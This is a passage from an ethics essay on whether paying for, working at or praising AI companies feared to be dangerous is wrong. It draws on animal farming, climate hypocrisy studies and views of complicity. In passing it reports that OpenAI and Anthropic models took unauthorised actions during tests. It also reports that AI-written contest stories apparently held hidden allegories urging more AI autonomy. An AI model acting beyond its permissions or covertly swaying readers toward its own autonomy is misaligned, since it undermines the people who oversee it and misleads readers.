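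If the researchers are right, the dismissals count heavily against premise 4. They count against it to some extent even if OpenAI is right, because safety staff now know they can lose their jobs over what they tell an outside evaluator. The three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

Staff may have had more success acting together. After models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions during tests, both companies moved to pause training while they investigated. Nolan attributes this partly to the growing concern that led more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies to sign the July letter. On 28 August, however, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

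Early in 2026 Anthropic also refused a demand from the Pentagon, a powerful customer, to let it use Claude for anything the law allows, which would have included autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. Garcés (2026), an animal advocate who was interviewing 50 experts about how to end factory farming, thought the refusal held a lesson for animal protection. But insiders' influence on government can disappoint the people who hoped for it. When Anthropic's draft of a federal AI law leaked that autumn, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that it was not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law.

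Animal farming has had few reformers who fit the satire. The best known is probably Temple Grandin, an animal scientist who designs equipment for slaughterhouses. In 1999 McDonald's began auditing its suppliers' slaughterhouses with methods she had developed, and the plants got better at stunning cattle with the first shot. Grandin supplied the expertise, but the plants had to comply because they could lose a very large customer, and McDonald's had faced years of criticism over the treatment of animals. Her success supports premise 4, though she improved how cattle are slaughtered and did not try to close the plants.

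Outsiders have also won large reforms. Carlsmith recalls being "floored" by the numbers when looking into campaigns that Open Philanthropy had funded to make companies switch to cage-free eggs. Such gains aren't always secure. In March 2026, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum reported that KFC, Nando's and other restaurant chains had dropped a pledge to improve chicken welfare.

### Knowing when to leave

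Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once contained a corporate version of premise 5, a commitment to pause development of more capable models under certain conditions, even if its rivals carried on. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026, on the grounds that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

This argument repeats premise 1. If rivals will carry on regardless, stopping will never seem worthwhile, however badly things are going. A reformer who joined because of premise 1 will therefore find it hard to act on premise 5. Anthropic may be right that pausing while rivals continue would achieve little, but then its promise to pause was never a good reason to trust the company.

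Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, rose to lead a research infrastructure team, and resigned in the late summer of 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the company made the world better. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he wrote that he still believed its leaders were sincere. But he argued that people who think their company is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to compromise on safety. He thought Anthropic had gone from doubting whether it should make models more capable at all, to staying near the frontier without speeding it up, to seeing progress towards self-improving AI as desirable.

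Zarkesh also thought the argument gave Anthropic a reason to think badly of its rivals, because the more it trusted OpenAI, the harder it would be to justify a race. Such distrust could undermine premise 4, since the companies have to trust one another to agree on a slower pace. Dario Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a leading company's safety advances spread to the others. According to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), Zarkesh replied that it is hard to lead by example once you have alienated the people you hoped to influence.

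Zarkesh gave Anthropic credit for costly decisions, including bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next big training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. Those decisions are hard to reconcile with the idea that its reformers have simply been captured. Zarkesh says he didn't see the extent of his motivated reasoning until he left, but he may be biased now too, because people who have resigned have a reason to believe they were right to go. His strongest evidence is the change in policy, which outsiders can check without trusting his account of anyone's motives.

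A reformer could guard against this drift by writing down, before she starts, what would make her leave, and giving the list to a friend outside the company. She might decide to leave if the company releases a model that its own safety team has rejected, or stops her from publishing a finding about danger. Carlsmith partly did this with his condition about public writing. He also thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and wished he were more confident that it would do so. But he did not say how to tell when that time had come, and one reader asked him how he would know.

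Leaving also does less good if nobody learns why. Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research team until February 2026, and Landymore found his resignation letter "painfully devoid of specifics". In *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma wrote that he had just wanted to say goodbye honestly and hadn't expected so many people to read the letter. He had no duty to write for them, but reformers who promise to leave if things go wrong are offering to warn the public, and to do that they have to say what went wrong.

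### Dirty hands

Even if the five premises hold for a particular researcher and she is right to join, she may still bear some guilt. The political philosopher Michael Walzer used the phrase "dirty hands" for a politician who does wrong because the alternative is worse, and who remains guilty even though it was the best thing to do.

Henrik Skaug Sætra, Mark Coeckelbergh and John Danaher applied the idea to people who study the ethics of AI in *The AI Ethicist's Dirty Hands Problem* (2023). Their related article *The AI Ethicist's Dilemma* (2022) begins with a researcher who discovers a serious problem with social media and has to decide whether to publicise it there. The more successful her posts are, the more they may strengthen the companies she wants to change. Sætra and colleagues conclude that working only with the tools the companies provide will sometimes be counterproductive, and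 that ethicists should also seriously consider political and more disruptive action. They think combining the two approaches may be best.

An employee can't so easily combine working for a company with campaigning against it, since her employer may object. But the idea of dirty hands explains why she might owe people something even if she was right to take the job. If joining was simply the right thing to do, she can treat it like any other good job, but if she has helped to put people at risk without their consent, even for their sake, she owes them an honest account of what she has seen and should keep checking whether she still needs to be there.

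## Publicly endorsing the product or its maker

When the teacher told several hundred strangers to try Claude, she may have brought Anthropic customers, though she gave it no money or labour herself. She also vouched for a company that she thinks may help to kill everyone, so readers who later hear her warn about AI may wonder whether she means it.

### From reporting to vouching

*Reporting* that a product works means saying truthfully what it did, such as that Claude solved 19 of 20 fraction problems. People who fear AI need accurate reports more than most people do, because they can't judge how dangerous a model is without knowing what it can do.

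*Recommending* a product means advising someone to use it. Honest advice depends on who is asking, so the teacher might tell one colleague to try Claude and another not to bother. *Promoting* it means trying to get more people to use it whatever their needs, for instance by offering a prize or posting a referral link. Someone who *lends their name* to the maker presents the company itself as trustworthy. If the teacher lets Anthropic put her photograph on its website, she vouches for Anthropic as well as its lesson plans.

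Whether a statement endorses a product depends more on context than on wording. "Claude is good at fractions" is a report in a list of test results, but a recommendation if someone has just asked which chatbot to buy. A reviewer can also promote a product by leaving out its failures, even if every sentence in the review is true. If the teacher would have posted nothing had Claude got 19 of the 20 problems wrong, she was doing more than reporting.

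### New customers and new staff

The simplest objection to endorsement is that it brings the company customers. Suppose five readers take out a year's subscription after reading the teacher's post. Together they pay $1,200, five times what she pays herself. Even if three of them would soon have subscribed anyway, her post brings in $480.

Her readers decide for themselves, so she isn't solely responsible for what they pay. If nobody acted on her post, she is like Aquinas's flatterer whose praise changed nothing. But blame depends on what she could expect when she wrote it, and people who tell hundreds of strangers to try something usually hope that some of them will.

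Praise for the maker can also attract staff. An engineer who joins a company because people she admires speak well of it may contribute far more to it than a few subscribers do.

### Praise that nobody reads

Some philosophers think that what an act expresses can make it wrong. Jean Hampton argued in *Correcting Harms versus Righting Wrongs* (1992) that a wrongdoer treats the victim as worth less than they are, and that this is a wrong in addition to the damage. In *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999), Robert Adams held that people can side with good or evil symbolically, and that this matters even when they can't change what happens. Thomas Hill argued in *Symbolic Protest and Calculated Silence* (1979) that one reason to denounce a grave injustice, even when doing so won't help the victims, is to dissociate oneself from the people responsible. If so, praising a wrong can presumably associate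 someone with it.

Suppose the teacher posts on a forum that everyone else has abandoned, so her post recruits nobody and damages no one's trust in her. If she wrote that Claude saves her an hour a week, it is hard to find anything wrong with the post. If she wrote that Anthropic is right to gamble with other people's lives, the post is objectionable even though nobody saw it. Similarly, someone can say that a cheap chicken tasted good without saying that it lived well.

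Praise for a product seldom extends to how the company made it. The objection that endorsers condone harm is therefore stronger against people who endorse the company itself, because its conduct is part of what they are vouching for.

Whether an endorsement insults the victims also depends on what the company is accused of. A novelist whose books a company took without permission could reasonably feel insulted when a fellow writer calls the resulting chatbot a marvel. If the accusation is that AI may kill everyone, the victims would include a teacher who recommends a chatbot for lesson plans and everyone who reads her recommendation, and few of them would see it as contempt for their lives.

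She could remove most of the implied approval by adding that she thinks Anthropic is taking a terrible risk. Her readers might still subscribe.

### A contest for the best coal-fired steak

The LessWrong commenter DanielW made the $2,000-a-death calculation in an argument about endorsement. In August 2026, DanielW asked why so many prominent people who warn about AI also invest in it or encourage others to use it. The main example was the Unslop contest, which offered rewards for good fiction written entirely by AI. Its organisers included Gwern, a well-known writer on AI and its risks, and the fiction writers Alexander Wales and Jamie Wahls.

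*Machining Friction*, written by an entrant, describes the contest's terms. Contestants had to build a system that produced a story of under 10,000 words, and no human could edit the result. The organisers bought AI as well as promoting it. They first promised semi-finalists $100 of computing, then by default bought each of them a subscription to Claude Max, an expensive version of the chatbot.

DanielW didn't demand that people who fear AI give it up. Climate activists burn some fuel, and DanielW thought that was fine. But if they ran a contest for the best steak cooked on a coal-fired grill and talked up the many uses of coal, people would rightly find it strange. Nobody would be surprised by a contest for the best veggie burger cooked with solar power. (Neither DanielW nor anyone who replied compared AI with animal farming. The steak is objectionable because of the coal, and nobody mentioned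 the cow.)

One reader replied that boycotts and divestment were far too small to matter to an industry with so much money behind it. DanielW answered that unpopular, unprofitable industries are easier for governments to regulate, and that promotion by someone known for worrying about AI has more influence than an ordinary purchase. Critics who worry about lost jobs or bad art mostly avoid promoting AI, and DanielW found it odd that some people who expect something much worse are among its keenest promoters.

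DanielW's main opponent thought that the contest did very little harm, and that some enjoyable stories might outweigh it. DanielW thought the benefit was roughly zero, because people already publish more fiction than anyone can read. He added that a contest for human writers would at least give some of them the pleasure of writing. The opponent replied that the organisers were writers themselves, who naturally wanted to know whether a machine could write well. DanielW called this a self-interested reason for adding to a catastrophic risk, and pointed out that Gwern had argued that people already write too much new fiction.

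*The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* describes a first impression that the stories were not slop but not especially good either, and adds that this is true of much human fiction. Gwern thought the best were worth the time to read. More surprisingly, Gwern concluded that many of the stories were hidden allegories about chatbots, often implying that AIs deserve more autonomy. In *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, the Hacker News user networked quoted this conclusion. Another reader went through one of the stories and couldn't find the allegory.

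If Gwern is right, the contest usefully showed that models may be subtly influencing readers in ways that even careful judges miss. Neither side in the LessWrong argument counted this as a benefit. The organisers can't claim much credit for it, because none of the judges expected it.

The steak comparison is persuasive because it seems wrong for *climate activists* in particular to run the contest. One grill adds almost nothing to global warming, and hardly anyone would object if a barbecue club with no views on the climate ran the same contest. But people who hear that activists are running it may conclude that the activists don't believe their own warnings. If they do, the loss of credibility will hurt the activists' cause far more than burning the coal will.

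### Hugs, Google Translate and a shirt

Much of the argument concerned DanielW's principle that any act of a generally harmful kind should be presumed harmful. If n acts have a total expected value of V and nothing distinguishes one from another, each has an expected value of V/n, which is negative whenever V is.

The opponent thought this presumption very weak, since the organisers knew roughly how much their contest would cost and what they hoped to get from it. DanielW agreed that it was weak, but replied that people who think the total harm is enormous should be the hardest to convince to add to it.

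The opponent used carbon emissions to argue that whether the presumption applies depends on how acts are grouped. If everyone stopped emitting carbon today, there would soon be a famine, so all future emissions together do more good than harm, and the presumption doesn't apply to them. It applies only if we pick out a smaller set, such as emissions beyond those we were going to make anyway. DanielW replied that nobody is choosing between all emissions and none, and that each act slightly shifts the likely total, which is already far too high.

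That seems right, but it makes the principle less useful. If what matters is the effect of a little more carbon or one more contest, we have to estimate that effect, and it makes no difference which set we put the contest in.

The opponent tried to show where such reasoning might lead by imagining someone who tells you not to hug your family because close contact spreads disease, pandemics can kill millions, and a hug gives only a moment's comfort. DanielW answered that human contact normally does much more good than harm, so there is no presumption against it, and that people should avoid parties in a bad pandemic. The opponent then supposed that the next coronavirus might be deadly enough to outweigh ten years of hugs. DanielW didn't think the risk was nearly that high.

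DanielW can therefore consistently condemn AI contests and still hug people. But the principle can't settle an argument between people who disagree about AI's overall effect. Someone who expects AI to do more good than harm will see the Unslop contest much as DanielW sees a hug.

The opponent's better example was Google Translate. He or she would have given up the whole recent revolution in AI to avoid the risk of extinction, so DanielW's principle seems to imply that it was wrong to praise Google Translate in 2017. On the weak version, though, the presumption is easily outweighed. Someone who told a tourist about the translation app clearly helped the tourist and could expect to benefit Google very little.

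Early in the argument, the opponent described someone who wears a shirt with an AI company's logo to the laundry room in the middle of the night because it is their last clean one. A neighbour might see it and like the company slightly more, but objecting would be absurd. DanielW said there was a massive difference between actively encouraging people to use AI and wearing a shirt because you are lazy.

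The wearer's intention explains only part of that difference. If she wore the same shirt, for the same lazy reason, to give a speech about the danger of AI, her audience might well take it as support for the company, and she should have foreseen that. The shirt is harmless in the laundry room mainly because almost nobody is there and nobody is looking to her for advice.

### Do people stop listening?

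The best evidence on how much a speaker's own conduct weakens a warning comes from research on climate change. In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) asked 3,646 Americans to imagine a talk by a leading climate researcher. He advises the audience to fly less, use less energy at home and take public transport, and he recommends one of six government policies, such as a carbon tax. Someone then asks how much energy he uses at home. Half the participants read that he has a modest house and a low energy bill, and the other half read that he has a large house and a high energy bill.

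Participants rated the researcher's credibility from −1 to +1. The average was +0.51 when his bill was low and +0.07 when it was high. *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility* (2016), an earlier paper by the same team, had found a similar gap. The scale exaggerates the loss of trust, because one of its six statements is that the researcher's behaviour matches his advice. A shift from strong agreement to strong disagreement on that statement alone would lower the score by 0.33.

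The effect on support for the policies avoids this problem, but it was smaller. On a five-point scale, support for five of the six policies was about 0.2 points lower when the researcher had the high bill. For renewable energy, the most popular policy, the difference was only 0.07 points and could have been chance. The participants were also more liberal than Americans in general. Nobody knows how long the effect lasts or whether it changes what people do.

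In a second experiment with 1,772 people, Attari and colleagues described researchers who used to fly a lot or waste energy at home but had since changed their habits. Even a partial change restored most of the lost credibility. If warnings about AI work the same way, the Unslop organisers could regain credibility by not running another contest.

The comparison is imperfect. The climate researcher broke his own advice by using a lot of energy in his large house while telling others to use less at home. Someone who uses an existing chatbot at work while asking governments to stop companies from training larger models doesn't break their own advice. A campaigner who keeps a subscription while calling for a boycott is much closer to the researcher.

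A climate researcher argues in Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect* that advice to stop smoking can be good even when it comes from a smoker. That is true, and people who can follow the arguments about AI should judge them on their merits. But most people can't check a claim that future AI might kill everyone, so they have to rely partly on whether the people making it seem to believe it.

In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), Jillian Jordan and colleagues proposed that people dislike hypocrites because hypocrites mislead them. When someone condemns a bad act, listeners infer that the speaker doesn't commit it. Hypocrites therefore get credit for virtue they don't have, and listeners feel cheated when they find out.

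The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* summarises five online studies on hypocrisy. In the first, 619 participants read four stories about possible wrongs, including a student cheating in a chemistry exam. They thought better of a character who condemned the wrong, but only if they didn't know how that character behaved. In the second, condemning an act improved a character's reputation more than denying having done it.

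In the third study, participants judged someone who illegally downloaded music more harshly if he had condemned illegal downloading than if he had falsely denied doing it, although the difference was fairly small (about a quarter of a standard deviation). In the fourth, participants judged people who condemned an act but admitted sometimes doing it no more harshly than people who did it and said nothing. In the final study, admitting to a different, equally serious wrong didn't help, which suggests that the admission works by correcting the false impression the condemnation creates.

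Another participant in the LessWrong discussion, a software developer who thought superintelligence would almost certainly escape human control, made an admission of this kind, so nobody who read it could later feel deceived. The developer disclosed paying for a $20 monthly subscription to check what the models could do, using AI tools at work to earn a living, and owning AI shares only through index funds.

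*On Being Honest About Dishonesty*, however, reports six studies with 3,545 participants, which found that people who say it is sometimes all right to lie, and behave accordingly, can lose more approval than hypocrites who say it never is. Jordan's honest hypocrites, by contrast, still endorsed the strict rule and admitted breaking it. A campaigner who says "nobody should pay for chatbots, and I'm ashamed that I do" might therefore seem more admirable than one who says that paying is fine for safety research, even if the second position is easier to defend.

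People can also accuse someone of hypocrisy just to avoid answering them. The University at Buffalo's *New theory explains moral reaction to hypocrisy* (2025) describes work by Schaefer and Jeffers, who used game theory to model how moral talk can send true or false signals. They think that blaming hypocrites is appropriate when it helps keep moral talk reliable, and that people misuse it when they only want attention or a political advantage. By that standard, it is fair to ask the Unslop organisers how dangerous they really think AI is, but not to conclude from their contest that AI is safe.

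### Praising the least bad company

Animal campaigners regularly praise companies even when they want those companies to stop selling animal products. They congratulate food companies for giving up eggs from caged hens, although cage-free hens can still live in crowded sheds and be slaughtered young. In 2005 Peter Singer and more than a dozen animal groups publicly expressed "appreciation and support" for the welfare standards that the American supermarket chain Whole Foods was drawing up for its suppliers. The legal scholar Gary Francione, who wants people to stop using animals altogether, objects that such praise makes customers more comfortable about eating animals.

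Whether he is right depends partly on where the new customers come from. Suppose cage-free eggs cause half as much suffering as ordinary ones. Switching one person from ordinary eggs then prevents as much suffering as bringing one former egg-eater back to cage-free eggs adds. The praise does harm overall only if it brings more people back to eggs than it persuades to switch.

If a company's product does a fraction r less harm than its rivals', the break-even number of new customers for each person who switches is

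r ÷ (1 − r)

For the eggs, r is 0.5, so the break-even ratio of new customers to switchers is 1. If Anthropic were 20 per cent less dangerous per dollar than its rivals, the ratio would be 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25, so praising it would do harm if it attracted more than one new user for every four who switched from a rival. People should therefore be more careful about praising a company when it is only slightly better than its competitors.

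This leaves out the main reason for the praise, which is to encourage companies to behave better. A company that is criticized just as harshly whatever it does has less reason to spend money on improving hens' lives. When the praise is for a cage-free policy, other companies also know what they would have to do to earn it, and campaigners can check whether they have done it. Saying "Anthropic is the responsible one" doesn't specify what OpenAI would have to do to earn the same praise.

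General praise of that kind may also help a company recruit. Samin complains in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* that OpenAI once hired a lot of talented people because it was a nonprofit, and that Anthropic now attracts such people by publicly saying what those worried about AI want to hear. If that is true, someone who calls Anthropic the best of a bad lot may help it hire the researchers who will make its models more capable, even if the speaker meant only that the other companies are worse.

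Praising a decision is safer than praising a company. Someone who thinks Anthropic was right to delay a large training run can say so and add in the same post that they wish it would stop training such models. They should also be ready to take the praise back. Anyone who publicly admired Anthropic's promise to pause had a reason to speak up again in February 2026, when the company dropped that promise.

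## Whether buying, working and endorsing differ in wrongness

Some of the teacher's critics would accept her subscription but object to her forum post. They could be right about her simply because the post brought Anthropic more money than her subscription did. That wouldn't show that endorsing is generally worse than buying, since many recommendations persuade nobody.

The most useful way to understand the claim that one act is more wrong than another is that the first would take more to justify. This allows for degrees of wrongness even if a wrong act is simply one that a person ought not to do. For example, being late for a train might justify pushing past someone, but not pushing them over. A justification means that the person did nothing wrong, whereas an excuse only reduces or removes the blame for a wrong act.

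### Three answers

The *purpose view*, as we can call it, holds that endorsing differs in kind from buying, because an endorser shares the company's purpose and a buyer need not. The view grows out of the Catholic distinction between formal and material cooperation. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre, a Catholic institute, explains that words meant to encourage a wrong can be formal cooperation, and that no further good aim excuses formal cooperation. A buyer can want the wrong to stop. If a farm let its hens out of their cages tomorrow, most of its customers would be pleased or wouldn't notice. But someone who has publicly defended the cages has sided with the farm, even if he never eats eggs.

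On the *effect view*, buying, working and endorsing differ only in how much harm a person can expect them to do, so how they rank in wrongness varies from person to person. The view focuses on the victims, and a caged hen is no worse off just because a customer approves of her cage. The view also explains why a head teacher who buys sixty chatbot accounts needs a better reason than a teacher who buys one.

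On the *participation view*, knowingly taking part in a grave wrong is always wrong, however small the part and whatever the role, and people differ only in how much blame they deserve. *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy* describes a version for buyers, in which someone whose purchase makes no difference is still complicit because they knowingly join in. For example, most people think it is wrong to buy a stolen bicycle even if the thief has ten other customers waiting. They would blame a rich man who wants a spare more than a poor man who needs it to get to work, but they would think both were wrong to buy it.

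*Against Market Complicity* rejects the starting point of the participation view, arguing that trading with people doesn't make us responsible for decisions we have no power to make. An employer isn't to blame for what her staff do with their wages, so perhaps a shopper isn't to blame for how a farmer treats his chickens. That seems too lenient if buying a chicken leads someone to raise another, because the shopper does have the power to decide whether to buy.

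### The same harm with a different intention

Suppose two men each pay an AI company $240 for a year's subscription. One wants help with his letters and hopes that governments will stop the company. The other hopes it will build superintelligence before anyone can object. Their payments have the same effect. On the purpose view, the second man's purchase is wrong in a way that the first man's isn't. On the effect view, the purchases are equally wrong. They are also equally wrong on the participation view, though on that view the second man deserves more blame.

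Both men are buyers, so their difference in purpose doesn't match the difference between buying and endorsing. An influencer may recommend a chatbot for a fee without caring whether the company survives the year. Even if the purpose view is correct, it distinguishes people by what they want, and some buyers, workers and endorsers have the relevant purpose while others don't.

It also leads to strange advice. We could tell the second man not to subscribe, but telling him to subscribe in a better frame of mind would be odd. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that a person's intentions seldom settle whether an act is permissible, though they affect what the act reveals about the person. That seems right here. The second man's hope doesn't make his $240 more dangerous, but it is a reason to think worse of him and to expect him to do more for the company when he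 gets the chance.

### The same intention with different harm

Suppose two teachers post the same recommendation with the same modest hopes. Nobody acts on the first post, but strangers share the second so widely that it brings in 5,000 subscribers, who pay $1.2 million. Neither teacher could have predicted this. Condemning the second teacher more would conflict with the *control principle*, which says that people cannot be morally assessed for what is due to factors beyond their control (MIT OpenCourseWare, *Session 15*). Someone who holds the effect view can respect that principle by counting only the effects a person could expect, which makes the two posts equally wrong.

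If the second post comes from an actor with ten million followers, she *can* expect a large effect, and she seems to need a much better reason for posting. The participation view has trouble explaining this. Suppose she is going to recommend the chatbot either to her sister or to all her followers. If both are wrong and differ only in blame, she has no more reason to choose one than the other. But she clearly ought to tell only her sister. A defender of the participation view could sensibly reply that some ways of taking part are more wrong than others, but this gives up the claim that the differences concern blame alone.

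### The same harm and intention with a different cost of refusing

Two cleaners work the same shift at an AI company's offices, and both wish the company would close. One would lose her flat if she quit, while the other has an offer of identical work across the street.

On both the purpose and effect views, the first cleaner may stay. On the purpose view, she is a material cooperator, someone who contributes to a wrong without intending it, and she has a good reason to do so. On the effect view, she may stay because eviction would be a far greater harm than any danger her mopping adds. On the participation view, she does wrong by staying but has an excellent excuse.

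Calling it an excuse seems too harsh. If her staying were wrong, a friend who helped her get the job would have helped her do wrong, and few people would tell the friend that. But a high cost doesn't always justify what someone does to avoid it. The servant who keeps his job by holding the ladder for a rapist has at most an excuse. The effect view explains this simply, since losing one's livelihood outweighs a very small contribution to harm but not a large one.

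What people give up by refusing also helps to explain why endorsing often looks worse than buying or working. A worker who refuses may lose her home, and a buyer who refuses may lose an hour a week. Someone who declines to endorse a company usually loses nothing, unless praising it is her job. So if all three would do the same harm, endorsing is normally the hardest to justify, and we can explain this without assuming that it is a different kind of wrong.

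### Six cases

Suppose that the case against an AI company is sound and that six people know it. A private user pays $240 a year for the company's chatbot and tells her friends that governments should shut the company down. An abstainer has never used a chatbot, but writes to a dozen readers that the company is right to risk everyone's lives. A cleaner works for the company and would lose her flat if she quit. A senior engineer makes the models more capable, could easily work elsewhere and stays because she enjoys the problems. A celebrity takes a fee to recommend the chatbot to ten million followers. An employee tests models for dangerous behaviour and says in public that her company should stop training larger ones.

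| | Purpose view | Effect view | Participation view | View the case supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User who condemns | Permissible with a good enough reason | Wrong if $240 adds more risk than her use can justify | Wrong, with modest blame | Effect |
| Abstainer who praises | Wrong even if he persuades nobody | Hardly wrong with a dozen readers | Wrong only if praise counts as taking part | Purpose |
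| Cleaner | Permissible, because her help is remote and her reason strong | Permissible, because leaving costs more than staying adds | Wrong but excused | Purpose and effect |
| Senior engineer | Wrong, because her help is close and her reason weak | Very wrong, because she contributes a lot | Wrong, with heavy blame | All three |
| Celebrity | Unclear, because she wants the fee and not the harm | Very wrong, because she can expect many new customers | Wrong, with heavy blame | Effect |
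| Employee who warns | Permissible if her tests aren't wrong in themselves | Right if she reduces the danger overall | Wrong, with little blame | Effect |

The two views agree about the cleaner, but they would disagree if she came to admire the company and mopped with enthusiasm. On a strict purpose view, she would then be a formal cooperator and would have to quit, even if she lost her flat as a result. On the effect view, nothing would have changed, because her work would have the same effect as before. It is hard to believe that a change of opinion could oblige her to make herself homeless.

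All three views condemn the engineer, but they disagree about what could make her job acceptable. On the purpose view, a strong enough reason would justify it, provided she doesn't share a wrongful aim. On the effect view, she would have to show that she adds little danger or prevents more than she adds. On the participation view, she could at most be excused for doing it.

Whether the engineer does more harm than the celebrity depends partly on how many of the celebrity's followers subscribe. If one in 10,000 subscribes for a year, the celebrity brings in $240,000, which is a thousand times what the user pays but may be less than the engineer is worth to the company. If one in a hundred subscribes, the figure is $24 million. We therefore can't decide which of the two women should stop first just from knowing that one works for the company and the other endorses it.

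The user's friends may tell her that she has no right to complain about a company she pays. In *On the Perception of Moral Standing to Blame*, Ghezae, Yang and Yu ran five studies with 1,316 Americans to test whether a critic's standing to blame depends on seeming committed to the moral value at stake. Her subscription may well make her seem less committed, but losing the standing to blame the company doesn't make her $240 payment any more harmful.

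The participation view is hardest to defend in the employee's case. If she makes a disaster less likely, telling her she ought not to be there means telling her to let it become more likely. Williams might have accepted that for someone who had spent his whole life opposing the work, as George had, but it would be strange to require it of everyone.

The effect view otherwise does well, but it doesn't account for the abstainer. His article, like the teacher's imagined post on the abandoned forum, is objectionable even if it changes nothing. But this vindicates only a small part of the purpose view, because only public approval of the wrong itself differs in kind, and most recommendations of a chatbot don't express that approval.

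### How people divide responsibility for meat

Surveys suggest that people assign responsibility more often to those who handle the animals than to consumers. *Jumping on the Bandwagon of Responsibility* (2022) reports a 2012 online survey of 1,003 Germans, who chose which groups should take responsibility for different parts of meat production. For how animals live, 73.9 per cent chose farmers and 30.5 per cent chose consumers. For slaughter, 71.3 per cent chose slaughterhouses and 20.9 per cent chose consumers. The researchers also asked people who had left consumers out to explain why. For how animals live, about a third of the answers were that a consumer has no influence, which is the inefficacy objection.

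*Animal health and welfare as a public good* (Clark, Proctor and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2020 survey of 521 people in the United Kingdom, in which 83.3 per cent held farmers responsible for animal welfare, 76.4 per cent the government and 65.3 per cent "you as a consumer". The higher figure for consumers may reflect the country, the eight years between the surveys or the way the researchers asked the question. Neither survey asked about blame, and someone can think that shoppers should help to fix a problem without thinking that they did anything wrong.

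Experiments come closer to isolating what buying adds. Flade, Messer and Imhoff (2024), in *Confronting Consumers' Complicity*, compared people who bought goods made in sweatshops with bystanders who didn't. In five exploratory studies with 1,460 participants, buying had a small effect, raising the perceived obligation to help the workers by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Across the whole project, including two later experiments with 778 and 528 participants, buying had a moderate effect when people judged abstract strangers and little or no effect when they judged themselves. People rated their own obligation fairly high even when they had bought nothing, so they weren't simply excusing themselves.

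Shoppers seem to care whether their purchase triggers production. *Who Receives Credit or Blame?* found that people were less willing to buy an unethically made product if the company would make it to order than if it was already in stock. The effect view predicts this difference, but the participation view doesn't obviously do so.

### Deciders, workers and users

In *Allocating Moral Responsibility to Multiple Agents* (Gantman, Sternisko et al., 2020), 144 Americans read a story based on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. One company made all the decisions about installing a faulty rig, another installed it and a third owned it. On a blame scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the company that made the decisions 78.8, the installer 60.8 and the owner 46.5. The company that made the decisions had also failed to trigger the rig's fail-safe, which may explain some of the extra blame it received.

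Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado, in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, found the opposite order. When one person told another to do something harmful, participants blamed the person who did it more than the one who gave the instruction. So people don't consistently judge the boss to be worse than the worker, or the reverse. Whether the wrongdoer is an organisation or an individual may matter too. Stanford's business school, describing six experiments by Arthur Jago and Jeffrey Pfeffer, reports that people see organisations as more unethical than individuals who do identical harm.

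Being easy to replace also seems to reduce responsibility. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, described a village where a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor build a ship together. The more substitutes the village had for a helper, the less responsible participants held that helper for the ship. All the outcomes were good, though, and people may be less willing to accept "someone else would have done it" from a person who helped cause a disaster.

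This fits the finding by Schneider and colleagues that people avoid immoral work mainly so that they don't take part in it themselves. In one of their experiments, the number of workers hired was fixed, so nobody could reduce it by refusing. The more morally motivated participants still held back, although taking the job would have let them make the work less harmful.

For AI, the closest studies concern particular accidents and misuse. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American mock jurors to divide the fault for harms such as a fake kidnapping among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI system. About 36 per cent gave the system some of the fault. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked again. In 27 to 73 per cent of these cases, depending on the counting method, some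 of the AI's share moved to the user or the victim and not just to the company. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that adding a developer to a story lowered participants' ratings of the user but hardly changed their judgements of the AI.

The users in these stories are closely involved in a specific harm, whereas the teacher only helps to fund a future model. None of these experiments compares a buyer, a worker and an endorser of the same company, so they don't show how most people would rank the six cases.

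### From blame to wrongness

Blame is also a poor measure of how wrong people think an act is. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, found that judgements of wrongness depended mostly on what a person believed and wanted, while judgements of blame and punishment depended on the harm as well. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review later research with the same pattern. People judge a failed attempt to hurt someone just as wrong as a successful one, but they blame a reckless person more when the damage is severe. The blame rating of 78.8 in the oil-spill study therefore can't show how wrong participants thought the company's decision was.

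Cushman's result gives the purpose view some support, since his participants considered a person's desires when judging how wrong an act was. But they may have been using "wrong" to assess the person's state of mind. To find out whether they thought intention changes what a person ought to do, researchers would have to ask what they would advise the two subscribers.

Questions that make people divide blame can also mislead. Gantman and colleagues asked participants, as an extra task, to share out exactly 100 per cent between the three companies. But two burglars who plan and carry out a burglary together can both be fully to blame for it. LMU Munich describes experiments in which people punished members of a group less than someone who had acted alone, apparently because they split the causal contribution among the group's members. If people judge a user less harshly merely because a developer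 is added to the story, that is poor evidence that she did less wrong.

The people making these judgments also often have a stake in the answer. Slaughterhouse workers interviewed for *They always think you're a killer* often blame bad conditions on consumers who want cheap meat. One asked what people expect the sheds to be like when three chickens cost five euros. The German consumers, as we saw, mostly held the farmers and the slaughterhouses responsible. In an experiment described by the British Psychological Society, 310 American meat-eaters read about cruelty on factory farms, and expressing outrage at the farms' owners made them feel less guilty.

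Loyalty also distorts judgements. Kupfer and colleagues report that people judge friends and relatives less harshly, and that strong partisans give less weight to a good excuse from the other side. An AI engineer and a campaigner against her company are likely to discount each other's good excuses in the same way.

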